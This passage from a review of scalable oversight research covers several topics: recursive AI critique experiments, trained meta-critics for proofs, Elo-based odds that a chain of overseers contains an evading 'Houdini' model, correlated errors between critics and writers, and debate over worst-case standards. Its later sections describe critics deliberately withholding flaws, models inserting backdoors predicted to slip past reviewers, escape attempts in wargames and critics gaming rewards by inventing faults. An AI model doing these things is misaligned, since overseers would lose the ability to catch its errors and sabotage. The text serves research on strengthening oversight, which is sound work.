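| Math, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Math, 72 billion | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7 billion | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72 billion | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the model's answers, and the last layer lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. Wen, Lou and colleagues instead emphasize that, in ten of twelve cases, people were more accurate than the average piece of AI work they were judging. The researchers take this as a sign that people can supervise a stronger model. But they had removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On every remaining question the model sometimes changed its answer. Two samples therefore often disagreed, which showed people where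 to look, and people would not have this help if the model were consistently wrong.

In a third set of experiments, models criticized their own work without people. Critiques at any layer rarely beat the original answers. The researchers also recorded how often Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer, depending on the two pieces of work it had to compare:

| Work being compared | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
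|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When two pieces of work agreed, the model almost always accepted them. When one was right and the other wrong, it did little better than chance. Extra layers of this kind pass errors on without correcting them. Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) recovered from two wrong answers 13.6% of the time at the first layer but 2.7% at the third. Both models are small, date from 2024 and had no special training as critics, so stronger or better-trained ones might do much better.

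### Training a critic of critics

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for mathematical proofs that comes closer to the 2018 proposal because it repeats the training as well as the critiques. Experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a critic learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the critic could get full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly but inventing its faults.

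Experts therefore scored the critiques too, and a second model learned to predict those scores by checking whether the claimed faults existed. The critic's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the second model's rating of its critique, so a perfect score prediction with a critique rated 0.5 now earned half the reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but these ratings came from the second model, so experts might not have seen the same improvement.

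As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so the team gave the experts several AI critiques of each proof. In the last two rounds, the models replaced the experts. They gave a proof a low score if enough critiques found a fault and most checks confirmed it, and full marks if the checks confirmed none of the claimed faults. Shao and colleagues report that these scores matched expert judgments well. Experts also graded the final model's best proofs and found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

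This is good evidence that several rounds need not ruin the training. But experts could still grade the results, and the long-term argument is about work they cannot grade. Repeated checking also misses some errors. The model's fully solved problems passed 64 separate checks. If each check independently has a 20% chance of catching a particular error, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. But a critic that cannot recognize the error will miss it in all 64 checks.

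Other recent work tries parts of the process. *EnGRICH* turns human critiques into lists of key points and trains a model called MetaCritic to check new critiques against such lists, including on examples that no person has critiqued. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a stronger model on critiques from a weaker one and reports steady improvement on benchmarks. It argues that a weak supervisor may be able to offer a useful criticism even if it can't solve or judge the whole task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

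### Estimating the odds for a whole chain

Nobody has run a long chain of assistants and people on tasks beyond human ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead estimate how likely such a chain would be to succeed. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

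p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers model an AI system's rating in a game as a function of its general ability. The rating stays flat until the system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps. If the line is steeper for the Houdini, the side trying to escape oversight, than for the Guard, progress in AI favors the Houdini.

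In a chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. The chance of success depends on whether Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of equal ability:

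| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

If helping to judge a task is easier than the task itself, smaller steps help until the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit. Otherwise, every additional step makes things worse. The 2018 proposals assume that helping to judge is easier.

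Engels and colleagues measured single steps in four games, then used the formula to estimate the success of a chain when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
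| Backdoor Code | Flag a program with hidden sabotage | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. Backdoor Code is the closest to critique. There the Houdinis' ratings rose much faster with ability than the Guards' did, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker ones.

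The percentages are extrapolations, since the researchers simulated only single steps and assumed that ratings would keep rising on the same trend. They also prompted models to deceive rather than training them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The figures are weak evidence about the real odds, but multiplying the probabilities of success is still correct for any chain of independent steps that must all succeed.

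### Critics that make the writer's mistakes

The steps may not be independent, especially if the critic and the writer come from the same model, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT did. Such a critic might be lenient towards the writer's answers, or it might share the gap in knowledge that caused the mistake.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured leniency by having models write fixes for real software problems and rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. The chance that a model rated a working fix above a failing one was 0.99 when it saw the fixes in a new conversation, as if a user had supplied them. The chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated a fix in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The ratings of faulty fixes rose most. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect, so starting a new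 conversation removes much of the problem. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws.

Some earlier reports of models preferring their own work are less reliable. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker rival is right to prefer its own answers every time. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ratings of the same kind of work in different settings.

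A new conversation does not help if the critic lacks the knowledge to see the mistake. A different model might help, but different models make many of the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. They also distinguished between models giving the same wrong answer and models giving different wrong answers.

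In one study, all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The overlap in errors also grew as models became more capable, which is a problem for a method meant to keep working as models improve.

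*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. That was an extreme case. Across the leaderboard in question, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, according to the summary by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

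Song tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. A new session of the model that had written the material, which the records identify as Claude Opus 4.6, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Together, one review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Song also discloses gaps in the records, including a run he excluded because he could not confirm where its text came from. Because the errors were planted, the test provides little evidence about mistakes that the writer makes itself and might also miss as a reviewer.

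*Broken by Default* (2026) does test such mistakes. It asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 programs they had written, each with a security flaw that a formal solver had proved. The models flagged 70, which suggests they can find some flaws in their own work, though a reviewer that flagged every program would have scored 89. The 19 they missed are a concern for a long chain because asking the same model again may not expose them.

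### Critics with aims of their own

A critic might also recognize a flaw and deliberately not report it. If training had given it a goal that honest reporting would hinder, it could reliably report ordinary bugs and withhold only the few that served that goal, so it would still score very well on tests with planted bugs.

The 2022 and 2024 experiments did not test whether critics deliberately withheld flaws they knew about. Engels and colleagues included deceptive models only as the systems under oversight, and the Guards overseeing them were always trustworthy. A more relevant test would be to train a critic to ignore one kind of bug, then see whether raters or a second critic could find what it left out.

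*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which developers need a trustworthy assistant to train one. It also suggests a more cautious use of assistants, in which developers would release a system only if people judged it safe both with and without AI help. This rule would prevent a dishonest assistant from winning approval for a system that people would have rejected on their own, but it offers no extra protection where their unaided judgment is worthless.

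### Whether oversight has to work in principle

How much these problems matter depends on what people expect oversight to achieve. On one view, a method must work in principle for systems of any ability. LessWrong's page on *scalable oversight* defines the problem as reliably supervising AI systems "even as they become smarter than humans". Christiano's worst-case standard is a strict version of this view. The reasoning is that a capable system with bad aims will look for the cases where oversight fails, so good average performance offers little protection. Developers may also come to rely on a method while models are weak and discover its limit only when a failure would be catastrophic.

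Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, argues for a different emphasis in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He accepts that some actions may be too subtle for anyone to understand, but he thinks the more central case is an AI system that takes a great many actions, each of which people could understand with enough time. The difficulty is then cost, and an assistant is useful if it lets people judge more accurately for the same money.

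Suppose a company has 100,000 hours of reviewer time. It could spend six minutes on each of a million actions or ten hours on each of 10,000. Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not far ahead of people. He finds it quite plausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a six-minute review, but implausible that it would escape notice if the project's whole budget went into checking it. He therefore thinks it is important to know how many judgments training will need. If larger models learn more from each judgment, developers could collect fewer judgments and make each one far more carefully.

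The two views differ most when a system can predict what its overseers will miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the backdoors that a coding model might insert. If the misses are random, each backdoor has a 90% chance of being caught, and raising that rate from 50% to 90% makes oversight much safer. But if the model can predict which backdoors reviewers will overlook, it can insert only those, and the same increase may improve safety very little. A critic that overlooks the same flaws as the model that wrote the code could make the misses easier to predict.

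Experiments could change minds on both sides. Shlegeris calls for research on how oversight quality changes with the resources put into it, particularly in auditing code for backdoors. His view would look too optimistic if detection stopped improving well short of 100% however much time reviewers had, or if it collapsed once developers trained a model to get past the reviewers. People who demand a guarantee would have more reason to accept a method without one if detection held up over several rounds with stronger writers, including writers trained to hide flaws that the testers knew about.

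A proof could also move them, if real people and models met its assumptions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical guarantees for a form of debate, and later work on when such guarantees hold against arguments built to hide an error. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one commenter agrees with treating oversight as a matter of cost but says that cost does not capture the problem of these hidden errors. More hours of review help with a flaw that takes a long time to find, but only if the reviewer can recognize it.
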